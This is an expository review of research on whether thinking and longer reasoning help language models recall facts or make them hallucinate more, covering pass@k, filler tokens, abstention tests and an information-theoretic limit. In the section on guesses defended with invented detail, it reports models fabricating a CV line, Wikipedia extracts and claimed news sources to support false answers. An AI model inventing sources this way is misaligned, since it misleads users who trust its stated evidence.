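Gekhman and colleagues tested whether thinking lets a model reach facts that it otherwise can't. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B two sets of 1,000 closed-book questions, SimpleQA Verified and EntityQuestions. EntityQuestions uses fixed templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?" and "Who is [X] married to?"

They sampled 100 answers to each question in each mode and calculated pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. If every attempt independently has probability p of being right,

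pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@k counts a question as a success if at least one of k answers is correct. At k = 1, this is ordinary accuracy. At large k, it measures whether the model can produce a correct answer at all, so a question can count as a success even if 99 of 100 answers were false. A correct answer with a 1% chance on each attempt has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 attempts.

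Thinking raised pass@k for all three models on both sets of questions. The gap between thinking on and off was often wider at large k than for a single answer, and thinking nearly doubled Qwen3-32B's score on SimpleQA Verified at some values of k. If thinking had only made already likely answers more likely, the gap should have narrowed as k increased.

Weaker models seemed to gain more, but the comparison measures gains as a percentage of the score with thinking off, which tends to make models that start low look as if they gain more. A five-point rise counts as 50% from a score of 10 but only 10% from a score of 50.

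Gekhman and colleagues found that thinking can help even with questions that need only one step. SimpleQA Verified labels the questions that need several steps, such as finding a film's director and then the director's birthplace, and they found no sign that thinking helped more with these. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, they couldn't rule out that it gave no benefit on the multi-step questions. But only about 10% of the set needs more than one step, so the estimates for those questions are very uncertain and the comparison could have missed a real difference.

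### Filler and recalled facts

Reasoning may help a model by giving it extra computation, regardless of what the text contains. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so a longer reasoning trace allows more computation before the answer.

Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning trace for each question with "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, and had the model answer again. Accuracy on SimpleQA Verified was 20.6% with thinking off and 26.2% with the filler. On EntityQuestions, it rose from 45.7% to 55.4%.

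With its real reasoning, the model scored about 28% and 57% on almost the same questions. The filler seems to recover well over half of the gain for a single answer, but it never fully matched real reasoning over larger numbers of attempts.

To check whether the model did better simply because its training favoured thinking mode, the researchers added a version with a single "Let me think." This version also ran in thinking mode and said nothing useful, but it did consistently worse than the long filler, so the length itself helped. On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit grew until the input reached about 2,000 tokens and then declined. Earlier studies of older models had found no benefit from filler, so the effect may depend on training a model to reason.

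The second possibility is that the content of the trace helps, because recalling related facts makes the answer easier to retrieve. In the traces, the model seldom made step-by-step deductions. More often it listed candidate answers, recalled facts around the subject or described a search it had no tools to run. Gekhman and colleagues used other model calls to extract the facts from each trace. They removed statements that only restated the question or that revealed the correct answer or the model's chosen answer. They then gave the model the remaining list in two ways, as background text with thinking off and as a replacement for the trace with thinking on.

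Both versions did much better than meaningless text of the same length. Even with thinking off, the list recovered most of the improvement in pass@k. With thinking on, it matched full reasoning on EntityQuestions with far less text.

The list could still mention the right answer, for example as one candidate among several. When the researchers removed every fact that mentioned it, the benefit shrank but remained well above that of the meaningless text, so the recalled facts help even when they don't mention the answer. But they help only if they are reasonably accurate, and a false fact in the trace makes a false answer more likely.

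The King of Nepal and Mary Engle Pennington examples were single cases of these two effects, and the experiments indicate that both are common. The experiments also cast some doubt on the idea that reasoning helps because it is structured, since part of the gain occurs without meaningful content and much of the rest comes from an unordered list of facts.

### Facts that are stored but hard to recall

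Calderon and colleagues first determined which facts each model had stored. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, collecting eight answers to every question with thinking on and eight with it off. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage, always with thinking off so that it could not succeed by working the fact out.

The strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. With thinking off, they still failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of all the facts, and with thinking on, they failed to recall 11% to 12%.

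In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the model had stored but could not recall directly, and only 5% to 20% of the facts that the model had not stored. Suppose a model has stored 960 of 1,000 facts but cannot directly recall 300 of those 960. If thinking recovers 60% of the 300, it adds 180 facts. If it recovers 15% of the 40 facts the model has not stored, it adds 6.

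The second rate is less reliable than the first because the strongest models have so few unstored facts to test. If a model has stored 95% to 98% of 2,150 facts, only about 40 to 110 remain. The test may have wrongly classed some of these as not stored, and the model may guess or infer others.

Thinking helped most where direct recall was worst. The table gives percentages of stored facts. "Rare" and "popular" refer to the least and most visited fifths of Wikipedia pages. The answer to a reverse question is the subject of the original sentence instead of its object.

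| Model | Facts or questions | Recalled with thinking off | Added by thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Popular | 84.6 | 11.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Rare | 63.3 | 20.1 |
| GPT-5 | Direct | 82.9 | 12 |
| GPT-5 | Reverse | 74 | 19 |

When models could choose from four options, they did at least as well on reverse questions as on direct ones. This suggests that the models had stored the link in both directions and that the difficulty was in producing the answer, not recognising it.

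Models trained to think were more likely to get a question right in nearly all of the eight attempts, which luck cannot explain. If thinking had raised the scores only by making answers more varied, a right one would have turned up more often by luck, but the models should not have become more consistent.

Calderon and colleagues got a different result when they prompted Google's Gemma 3 models, which have no thinking mode, to reason step by step. Most became more likely to give at least one right answer but less likely to be right every time. GPT-4.1, prompted the same way, improved modestly on both measures. The benefit may therefore depend on training, and users may not get it just by asking an ordinary model to think. The models also differ in size and data, so other explanations are possible.

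All the facts come from Wikipedia, which developers almost certainly include in their training data. Models would have stored far fewer facts from company records or obscure research, so thinking would have less to recover in a test on those.

### Right answers that turn wrong

Calderon and colleagues mention that models know some facts only with thinking off. They count a fact as known if the model succeeds in either mode, so their summary of what each model knows slightly overstates performance with thinking on.

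In *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran five sizes of Qwen3 on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, with thinking off and with thinking on. They counted how many answers changed from wrong to right and how many changed from right to wrong when thinking was on. The figures are percentages of all questions.

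| Model size (parameters) | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 12.3 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| 4 billion | 12.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| 8 billion | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| 14 billion | 10.5 | 6.8 | 3.7 |
| 32 billion | 10.2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |

Thinking helped on balance at every model size, but for the 8-billion-parameter model it made more than six correct answers wrong for every ten wrong answers it corrected. On NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into Google, thinking corrected 9.4% of the same model's answers and made 8.1% wrong. Overall accuracy therefore changed little, and accuracy alone would not show that more than one answer in six had changed between right and wrong.

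The recovery and harm rates from Zhang's work on revision show the contrast between facts and maths more clearly. On TriviaQA, thinking corrected about 25% of the 8-billion-parameter model's wrong answers and turned about 14% of its right answers wrong. On NQ-Open, it corrected 15% of wrong answers and spoiled 21% of right ones. On school maths, it corrected 60% and spoiled 1%. Trivia questions, again, give the model little to check an answer against.

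In one example, the model is asked which country administers Christmas Island and correctly answers Australia with thinking off. With thinking on, it confuses the island with British territories and answers the United Kingdom.

Wang and colleagues call such cases "thinking-induced hallucination", but the table doesn't show how many of them thinking caused, because some may be due to chance. If a model gets a question right half the time in either mode, there is a one in four chance that it will be right with thinking off and wrong with thinking on. Two runs in the same mode would also produce such changes, but the table doesn't compare runs in the same mode.

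Their training data offers a rough check on how many of these changes reflect a real difference between the modes. For about 76,500 TriviaQA training questions, they sampled six answers in each mode and kept the questions on which one mode was clearly better. For the 8-billion-parameter model, a question qualified if thinking off gave at least three more right answers out of six, or thinking on gave at least five more. Only about 7.5% of the questions qualified in either direction, while 19% of the test answers had switched between right and wrong. The two sets of questions differ and the cut-offs are strict, but many of the switches were probably due to chance or occurred on questions where the two modes do about equally well. The net gains are less affected, because random changes in the two directions tend to cancel out.

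Some of the harm seems systematic, because training can reduce it. In Wang and colleagues' method, the model answers each training question several times in both modes. The method scores each answer against the whole group, so training discourages reasoning that does worse than a direct answer. This raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six sets of factual questions from 22.8% to 25.5%. It also reduced right-to-wrong changes on the three sets where the researchers counted them.

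Choosing the mode in advance worked less well. A classifier that predicted from the question whether thinking would help scored 21.5%, compared with 22.8% when thinking was always on. It is apparently hard to tell from a question's wording whether reasoning will lead to a wrong answer.

### Questions about a supplied scene

The tests described so far depend on the model's stored knowledge. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the model all the information it needs, and a program supplies the correct answer. About half of the questions concern simple grid worlds containing balls, keys, doors, fire and rising water. A question about what is visible might be "How many blue balls are there?", and one about cause and effect might be "Will the gate stay open after someone removes a key?" Other tests use chess positions and long records of an AI agent's work at a Linux command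 line.

The table shows the percentage of questions that two models answered wrongly with thinking off and with thinking on at a medium setting.

| Questions | Claude Sonnet 4.6, off | Claude Sonnet 4.6, on | GPT-5.5, off | GPT-5.5, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, what is visible | 2.8 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Grid, cause and effect | 19.7 | 24.0 | 24.5 | 25.3 |
| Grid, all | 7.2 | 7.7 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
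| Chess, cause and effect | 49.0 | 44.0 | 43.0 | 1.0 |
| Chess, all | 39.7 | 19.8 | 48.3 | 0.3 |
| Command line, cause and effect | 10.4 | 9.4 | 6.6 | 0.9 |
| Command line, all | 20.8 | 17.8 | 13.6 | 5.9 |

In the grid worlds, turning thinking on cut Sonnet's errors about what was visible by more than half and raised its errors about cause and effect by about a fifth. Claude Opus 4.6 followed the same pattern. Its errors about what was visible fell from 3.7% to 1.7%, and its cause-and-effect errors rose from 20.1% to 25.2%. GPT-5.5's error rates hardly changed. Liu and colleagues suggest that careful reading is enough to answer questions about what is visible, while predicting what will happen next gives a model more chances to invent steps.

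That explanation doesn't fit all of the results. Questions about cause and effect in chess also require looking ahead, and thinking reduced errors there. For the grid worlds, the paper gives separate error rates for the six hardest of the nine levels that test cause and effect. On those six, Sonnet's average error rate fell from about 30% to 28% with thinking on, and Opus's from about 31% to 29%. The overall increase therefore seems to come from the three easier levels, which is limited evidence that thinking harms causal reasoning in general.

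The large gains in chess may overstate the effect of thinking, because models with thinking off could write no more than 256 tokens, while those with thinking on had another 16,000 for their reasoning. A model may do a lot of reasoning in its visible answer when it has room, as Qwen3's maths answers show, but a short limit prevents that. For this reason, Liu and colleagues treat the gap between thinking and standard models in the command-line test as an upper bound on the effect of thinking. The short limit should favour thinking, however, so it can't explain why thinking made some grid results worse.

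### Accuracy and abstention

Most of these studies measure accuracy, though several discuss hallucination. How far their results apply to false statements depends on how they treat abstentions.

| Study | What it measures | How it treats an abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Gekhman and colleagues | Questions answered correctly at least once in k attempts | Same as a wrong answer |
| Calderon and colleagues | Facts answered correctly in most attempts | Leaves it out |
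| Wang, Zheng and colleagues | Questions answered correctly | Same as a wrong answer |
| *HalluWorld* | Questions answered wrongly | Allows it only on questions about uncertainty |
| *DeclineCraft* | Unanswerable questions on which the model admits it lacks the answer | Counts it as correct |

The hallucination ratio is the share of responses that are neither correct nor abstentions. If thinking raises accuracy by 7 points, the ratio falls unless abstentions drop by 7 points or more. In the first two studies, abstentions were probably too rare to matter much, so the gains in accuracy are likely to be real reductions in false answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted 99% of SimpleQA Verified when its makers tested it, and fewer than 5% of the answers in Calderon and colleagues' test were abstentions or otherwise impossible to mark as right or wrong. In the Qwen3 table, some of the answers counted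 as going from right to wrong may have become "I don't know".

Turning thinking on had mixed effects on *HalluWorld*'s uncertainty questions, which allow a model to say that it can't tell. Sonnet's error rate stayed at 1.1% in the grid worlds and fell from 41.3% to 36.5% in the command-line test. GPT-5.5's error rate in the command-line test rose from 19.2% to 23.1%, though the model improved on every other kind of question there.

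The most direct test of abstention is in *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026), which has 300 questions about features added to the video game *Minecraft* after its document collection's cut-off date. If a feature was also added after a model's training, the model should say that the information is missing. Another 700 questions can be answered from older pages of the game's wiki. Thirteen of the models tested could run with thinking on or off.

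When these models had no documents to consult, turning on thinking made eight of them significantly less likely to respond that they lacked the answer, by 14 percentage points on average, and made none significantly more likely to. *AbstentionBench* had found that models trained to reason abstained less, but that training could also have changed them in other ways. Here each model had the same weights in both modes, so the drop came from turning on thinking.

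This fits with Calderon and colleagues' finding that thinking recovers many facts a model has stored but few that it hasn't. On questions outside the model's knowledge, thinking is therefore unlikely to help and may lead the model to answer instead of abstaining. A test with only answerable questions would miss this effect.

Most of the abstentions lost when thinking was turned on became denials that the item existed. For example, copper horse armour gives 4 points of protection. When asked for that figure, with thinking on and five wiki passages to read, Qwen3-32B replied that no such item was recognised and that the armour would give 0 points. It then gave the figure for golden horse armour.

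The finding about thinking no longer holds in the same form under a looser rule that treats such denials as abstentions rather than hallucinations. Thakur and colleagues prefer the strict rule, which counts them as hallucinations, because a missing page doesn't prove that something doesn't exist. A player who has seen the armour would spot the mistake, but a program acting on the reply might not. The strict rule also fits the usual definition of hallucination better, since the model presents something false as fact.

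Supplying documents had a more consistent effect than turning thinking on or off. In 38 of the 40 combinations of model and thinking setting, searching the wiki once before answering made the model significantly more likely to admit a gap. When given the search results, some models did better with thinking on and others did worse.

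## Tests that lengthen the reasoning, and the limit theory sets

Switching thinking on or off compares some reasoning with none. Many models also let users adjust the amount of reasoning, so testers can check whether more of it keeps helping. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested 14 reasoning models this way in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*. On closed-book questions, longer reasoning seldom produced more correct answers and often produced more false ones.

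### Three ways to lengthen reasoning

Zhao and colleagues used 800 questions from SimpleQA, 600 from the closed-book part of FACTS, and all 824 from FRAMES. Questions in FRAMES combine several facts, such as "What Pink Floyd album came out the year Pablo Picasso died?" They first posted their results in September 2025 and later revised them, with experiments that ran until March 2026.

The researchers lengthened the reasoning in different ways depending on the model. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, gpt-oss-20b and Grok-3 mini have an effort setting, such as low, medium or high. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 have a reasoning budget in tokens, which ranged from 256 to 2,048 for the Gemini models and from 1,024 to 4,096 for Claude. For the other five, two Qwen3 models and three small models trained on the traces of DeepSeek-R1, the researchers used budget forcing.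 Whenever the model was about to stop reasoning, their software added the word "Wait" to make it continue, up to 12 times per question.

A small token budget can cut a model off partway through its reasoning, while budget forcing makes it continue past the point where it would normally stop.

The researchers told most of the models to answer only if they were sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". Given this prompt, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer more than 80% of the questions, so the researchers gave those two a prompt that didn't mention abstaining. They also told Claude to use its whole budget. GPT-4o mini judged the answers, and people who checked 300 of its labels disagreed with two of them.

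### More reasoning, few extra correct answers

Accuracy hardly changed for most models. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as much reasoning at high effort as at low, but its accuracy stayed almost the same on all three tests. On FRAMES, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b gained 3 to 5 points between low and medium effort, then gained nothing more at high effort.

The two Gemini models were the main exception. On SimpleQA, both gained more than 6 points when their budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but raising it to 2,048 added nothing. The smallest budget had often stopped them too early. In one FRAMES question, the model has to work out who would have been the British prime minister when Princess Diana was ten if she had been born three years earlier. With 256 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro got as far as moving her birth to 1958 and then answered Harold Macmillan. With 512 tokens, it calculated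 that she would have turned ten in 1968 and correctly answered Harold Wilson.

The number of wrong answers changed much more than the number of correct ones. The table shows the models whose hallucination ratio on SimpleQA clearly rose or fell as their reasoning got longer.

| Model | Change in hallucination ratio, in points |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | +25 |
| GPT-5 mini | more than +15 |
| o3-mini | +12 |
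| GPT-5 | +9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | more than +5 |
| Grok-3 mini | −4.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | more than −12 |

GPT-5 mini's reasoning grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens per question, and that of the other three OpenAI models in the table also grew more than eightfold. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, one of the models trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, improved the most, but it still hallucinated more than the similar Qwen3-8B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

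The wording of the prompt could affect the rate of false answers far more than the length of the reasoning does. Qwen3-8B gave false answers to 30% of the SimpleQA questions when the prompt invited it to abstain, and to more than 90% when it didn't. Without that invitation, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash also exceeded 70%, and longer reasoning didn't consistently lower the share of false answers for any model. A model that already answers nearly every question can't abstain much less often, so a test without the invitation could easily miss the main effect of longer reasoning.

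### Where the new wrong answers came from

To find out what drove these changes, Zhao and colleagues compared each model's answers to the same question at two lengths of reasoning and picked out the cases where only one answer was a hallucination. For gpt-oss-20b on SimpleQA, 95% of the new hallucinations at high effort were on questions it had declined to answer at low effort. The share was above 85% on the other two tests.

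The improvements also came mostly from abstention. Of the hallucinations that Grok-3 mini avoided on SimpleQA by reasoning longer, 93% became abstentions and 7% became correct answers. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, 89% became abstentions. On FRAMES, however, when Gemini 2.5 Pro's budget rose from 256 to 512 tokens, about 72% of the hallucinations it avoided became correct answers. That fits the Diana example, in which the model had the facts but needed more tokens to combine them.

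The flat accuracy shows that gpt-oss-20b's additional answers were mostly wrong. The 95% figure doesn't by itself show that answering more was a mistake. If the model had answered 100 questions it used to decline and got 60 of them right, the 40 wrong answers would still all have come from earlier abstentions.

GPT-5's F-score on SimpleQA stayed at around 52% while its reasoning grew tenfold. An F-score stays level only if the share of additional answers that are correct is about half the score. This implies that roughly 26% of GPT-5's additional answers were correct, compared with about 74% of the answers it gave at low effort. The additional answers would raise its net score only if the penalty for each wrong answer were less than about a third of a point.

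### The first few hundred tokens

Zhao and colleagues also ran six of the models with thinking off or, for the two GPT-5 models, at a minimal setting that produced no reasoning on these questions. The table compares these runs with the shortest reasoning they tested, giving the percentages of SimpleQA questions that each model answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined.

| Model | No reasoning | Short reasoning |
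|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20 / 25 / 55 | 41 / 15 / 44 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 / 82 / 3 | 22 / 41 / 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13 / 29 / 58 | 22 / 48 / 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23 / 38 / 40 | 26 / 46 / 28 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4 / 77 / 19 | 3 / 30 / 67 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 / 49 / 47 | 3 / 33 / 64 |

GPT-5 gave twice as many correct answers and fewer wrong ones. Qwen3-8B's hallucination ratio fell by 47 points without any gain in accuracy, so it was only declining more questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave more correct answers but also many more wrong ones, because it had previously declined most of the questions.

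On the same questions, GPT-5 mini's hallucination ratio was 82% without reasoning, 41% at low effort and more than 55% at high effort. A tester who only switched reasoning on at low effort would correctly report that it halved hallucination, while one who only raised the effort from low to high would correctly report that it made hallucination much worse.

### Several short attempts

Instead of reasoning for longer, a model can use more computation by answering a question several times and taking a vote, a method called self-consistency. Zhao and colleagues also tried this on five models, with up to 15 answers to each question. It barely changed accuracy for most of them, but it lowered the hallucination ratio for all five, by 8 points for GPT-5 mini and by more than 15 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B.

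Most of that reduction again came from abstention. On SimpleQA, abstentions replaced 74% of the hallucinations that GPT-5 mini avoided and 97% of those that Qwen3-8B avoided. On FACTS, by contrast, two thirds of the hallucinations that Gemini 2.5 Flash avoided became correct answers.

Voting probably makes a model more cautious because wrong guesses tend to differ, while "I don't know" is always the same answer. If six of 15 attempts are abstentions and the other nine are spread over four different years, the abstention wins. A single long trace lacks this mechanism, so the model has to judge its own certainty at the end.

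An outside rule can decide whether a model should answer. *Is That Your Final Answer?* (2025) let reasoning models refuse a question when their confidence was too low, and found that longer reasoning then improved results in settings that allow refusal. So extra reasoning can provide useful information about whether to answer, even if models often use it badly when asked to decide for themselves.

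### Guesses defended with invented detail

The traces give some idea why a model might become more likely to answer. One SimpleQA question is about the year the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of AAAI, an association for AI researchers. At low effort, gpt-oss-20b considered 2011, 2012 and 2014 and then declined to answer. At high effort, it suggested 2005, made up a line on his CV that gave that year, and then wrote that it remembered seeing his name in the association's list for 2005. After going back and forth several times, it answered 2005, but the correct year is 1993.

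Gemini 2.5 Flash did something similar when asked what bond a Florida jail set for Jeffrey Epstein in July 2006. The correct answer is $3,000. With 256 tokens, its reasoning broke off before it had an answer, and it abstained. With 512 tokens, it reported that CNN, the New York Times and court documents all gave the figure as $2 million, although it had no search tool.

Longer reasoning can also reach a correct clue and then reject it. A FRAMES question asks for the main villain of a game released ten years before *Tiny Tina's Wonderlands*, by the same developer. The answer is Handsome Jack, from *Borderlands 2*. *Wonderlands* came out in 2022, but at high effort gpt-oss-20b's reasoning dated it to 2024 and therefore looked for a game from 2014. Late in the trace, it included the fact that *Borderlands 2* came out in 2012, ten years before 2022, but rejected this and returned to 2014. The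 model then answered "The Ark", a villain it had supported with made-up Wikipedia extracts. At low effort, it declined to answer.

Zhao and colleagues call this pattern confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes. They found that when gpt-oss-20b answered SimpleQA questions incorrectly, its final answer first appeared 46% of the way through the trace at low effort and 17% at high effort. The answer also recurred more often in the longer traces.

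These numbers are weaker evidence than they look. The high-effort traces were more than eight times as long, so a guess 17% of the way through one came after about three times as many tokens as a guess 46% of the way through a short trace. Longer text also has more room for repetition. And because the researchers tracked only wrong answers, we can't tell whether the model repeats and defends its correct answers just as much. The examples show that a model can talk itself into a false answer, but not how many of the new hallucinations arose this way.

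### The information limit

Zhao and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why more reasoning adds so few correct answers. The argument applies to what they call arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, which nobody can work out from the question or from other facts.

Let A be the true answer, drawn from m equally likely candidates. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, and one bit of information halves the number of equally likely candidates. With 1,000 candidates, the uncertainty is log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. The mutual information I(A; X) is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about A.

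The argument then has three steps.

1. Training ends and the model stays fixed. Whatever it holds about this particular answer is I(A; model), which is zero if the training text contained nothing about it.
2. A procedure without search can only put queries to the model and process the replies. Each query may depend on earlier replies, so this covers long traces, repeated sampling, and procedures that draft, check and revise.
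3. The replies depend on the true answer only through the model, and the final answer depends on it only through the replies. This gives a chain: true answer → model → replies → final answer.

A standard theorem called the data-processing inequality holds that information about the first item in such a chain can't increase from one link to the next:

I(A; final answer) ≤ I(A; replies) ≤ I(A; model)

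Reasoning can therefore lose information about the answer or preserve it, but it can't add any. Another standard result, Fano's inequality, converts this into a minimum error:

Probability of not giving the correct answer ≥ 1 − (I(A; model) + 1) / log₂ m

For 1,000 equally likely answers and a model with no stored information, the lower bound on the error rate is 1 − 1 / 9.97, or about 90%, no matter how much the model reasons.

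The bound is quite loose. A random guess among 1,000 candidates is actually wrong 99.9% of the time. If the model had 5 bits of information about the answer, enough to narrow the field to about 31 equally likely candidates, the formula would guarantee only that the error rate is at least 40%, although a guess among those 31 is wrong 97% of the time. The formula is much more useful for showing that a limit exists than for predicting a score.

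### From errors to hallucinations

Fano's bound counts an abstention as an error, so it doesn't directly limit hallucination. To connect the two, let C, W and A now stand for the numbers of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and multiply and divide the hallucination ratio by the number of attempts:

W / (C + W + A) = (C + W) / (C + W + A) × W / (C + W)

Hallucination ratio = coverage × error rate among attempts

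For GPT-5 mini at low effort, coverage was 62.7% and the error rate among attempts was 64.8%, which gives a hallucination ratio of 40.6%.

If longer reasoning raises coverage from 50% to 75%, the error rate among attempts must fall by a third to keep the number of hallucinations the same. The information limit makes this unlikely when the model has stored little about the additional questions it attempts. In the example with 1,000 candidates, accuracy can't exceed about 10%, so a model that answers 60% of the questions must give false answers to at least 50% of all questions, while a model that answers 20% may give false answers to as few as 10%.

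Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics does not predict a rise in coverage. Coverage rose in some models and fell in others, and they leave the cause to later work. *AbstentionBench* describes a similar experiment, which limited the reasoning of s1.1, an open model, to between 512 and 4,096 tokens on problems from four reasoning datasets. With longer reasoning, the model got more of the answerable problems right but recognised fewer of the ones it should have declined. The paper suggests that the rewards used in training may favour definite, confident answers. If so, developers could change the effect by changing the rewards.

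### What the limit leaves open

The theorem limits what a procedure can get out of a model, and a model's first answer may fall well short of that limit. Experiments by Gekhman and colleagues showed that thinking can help a model recall facts that it has stored but can't produce directly. This is consistent with the theorem, because the information was already in the model.

A model can also work out an answer from other facts. A model that knows the dates of Harold Wilson's terms doesn't need to store the prime minister for each day separately. Zhao and colleagues treat most real questions as a mixture, in which reasoning can help a model combine facts but not supply missing ones.

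Real facts are also less arbitrary than those in the theorem's model. A name may hint at a nationality, and some answers are far more common than others, so guesses can be right more often than the formula for equally likely candidates allows. A more general version of the bound replaces log₂ m in the numerator with the actual uncertainty about the answer.

A model may also have seen a fact in training but stored it poorly. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) gives a limit for this case. If a model has B bits of memory for M unrelated facts, each with K equally likely answers, it can recall all of them perfectly only if B / M is at least log₂ K. With 1,000 possible answers, the model needs about 10 bits per fact. A model with only 5 would get some facts wrong even though all of them were in its training data. This limit, too, applies to memorising unrelated facts and is not meant to explain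 every hallucination.

Language models make many errors even when they know the relevant facts. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested models with questions that require a choice between two candidates. It separately asked for the fact that rules out the wrong candidate and the fact that fits the right one. One Claude model knew both facts for 76% of the questions but still chose wrongly on 19% of those. These cases made up 61% of all its errors, and better reasoning could in principle have avoided them by using the facts the model knew. Complete ignorance accounted for at most 5.5% of its errors.

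### With search and without it

With a search engine, the chain assumed in the theorem no longer holds, because the replies then depend on the true answer through the search results as well as through the model. The limit rises to the information in the model and the search engine combined.

Zhao and colleagues tested this with GPT-5 mini on 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, which is designed to require a lot of searching. One question asks for the title of a 1980s animated film, given only that a 2023 article analysed its allegory and that the article's author shares a name with the winner of an architecture medal. The table shows the percentage of questions with each outcome when the model could search.

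| | Least reasoning | Most reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 41.2 | 53.0 |
| Wrong | 16.6 | 8.0 |
| Abstained | 42.2 | 39.0 |

More reasoning raised accuracy by 11.8 points and cut the hallucination ratio by more than half. Abstentions fell slightly, so greater caution can't explain the improvement. The error rate among attempts dropped from 29% to 13%.

Without search, the same model wrote nearly 20 times as much reasoning on the same questions but was no more accurate, and its hallucination ratio rose by more than 10 points. The contrast fits the theory well. However, a model that reasons longer with a search tool can also run more searches and read more pages, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of reasoning from the benefit of extra evidence. Separating them would require giving the model the same documents at every length of reasoning.

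### Later and larger models

Most of the 14 models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. By March 2026, Jackson and colleagues had published AA-Omniscience results for several models at more than one effort setting. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly, then the percentage answered wrongly, which is calculated from the accuracy and the guessing rate.

| Model | No reasoning | Lower effort | Higher effort |
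|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 28 / 62 | 37 / 47 | 41 / 49 |
| GPT-5 mini | 18 / 72 | 22 / 33 | 24 / 41 |
| GPT-5.2 | 29 / 43 | 38 / 38 | 44 / 45 |
| Nova 2.0 Lite | 14 / 73 | 16 / 67 | 18 / 74 |
| Nova 2.0 Pro | 16 / 64 | 22 / 68 | 22 / 70 |
| gpt-oss-20b | – | 14 / 74 | 16 / 79 |
| gpt-oss-120b | – | 16 / 66 | 22 / 72 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 47 / 45 | 56 / 40 |

In four of the five models with results for all three columns, the share of wrong answers fell with some reasoning and rose again with more, as it had for GPT-5 mini in Zhao and colleagues' test. This is a useful replication because a different organisation ran this test with different questions. For GPT-5, the rise was small, at about one percentage point.

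The newer models gained more correct answers from extra reasoning effort than Zhao and colleagues' results would suggest. Between its medium and highest settings, GPT-5.2's correct answers rose by 6 points and its wrong answers by 7, so nearly half of the additional answers were right. Gemini 3 Pro gained 9 points in correct answers and gave fewer wrong ones, even though its guessing rate rose from 85% to 91%. These models may have stored more of the facts, which leaves more for reasoning to recover.

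Results from late 2026 cover only the higher reasoning settings. On the newer version of the test, Artificial Analysis lists Claude Fable 5.2 at high, extra high and maximum effort. Accuracy rises from 77% to 78% and then 79%, while the rate of wrong answers, inferred from the net scores, stays at 12% or 13%. On the older version, GPT-6 Astra had a net score of 44 at high effort and 43 at extra high. At these settings, more reasoning seems to make little difference either way. The choice of model matters far more, since Astra and its predecessor had very different guessing rates at the same maximum setting.

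More effort also didn't reliably lower the rate in tests of other kinds of hallucination, including the legal questions in HalluHard. Liu and colleagues found no steady gain from more effort in the grid worlds of *HalluWorld*, where the information limit doesn't apply. GPT-5.5's error rate hardly varied between settings, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly worse at all four thinking settings than without thinking. Claude's rate of errors about cause and effect was highest at the maximum setting, at 27%.

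*Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on psychiatric cases, some of which lacked the information needed for a diagnosis. Without thinking, the model gave a diagnosis anyway in 24.2% of the incomplete cases. This rate fell to 18.9% with a thinking budget of 128 tokens, but rose to 23.2% with 2,048 tokens. With 2,048 tokens, the model also withheld a diagnosis in 71% of the cases that did contain enough information, about as often as with less reasoning.

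More reasoning effort doesn't always increase hallucination, even where that might be expected. In *PhantomBench* (2026), a test about things that don't exist, gpt-oss-20b hallucinated less at medium effort than at low. Yu and colleagues surveyed 58 sources and found no well-matched comparison in which a specific change improved a model's reasoning while making it less reliable about facts. The closed-book results don't contradict this, because the models that hallucinated more in Zhao and colleagues' tests were mostly no better at finding the correct answer and had only become more likely to give an answer.

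## False statements inside the reasoning

Many models show their reasoning, so researchers can look for where a false statement first appears and see whether the model repeats it, corrects it or drops it. In one trace that Yu and colleagues discuss, a model gave the remainder of 1,024 divided by 33 as 29 instead of 1 and used that number in later calculations. Someone who saw only the wrong final answer wouldn't know which step to fix.

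A reasoning trace is text that the model generated, and it may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Some companies publish only a summary of the trace, or nothing. Readers can also disagree about where the reasoning went wrong. Two people who independently marked 48 traces for Yu and colleagues agreed on the location of the first error in 41.

A false statement in the reasoning may not have caused the wrong answer that follows it. The question may be hard, which makes both more likely. To test for cause, researchers have to change the false statement and see whether the answer changes too.

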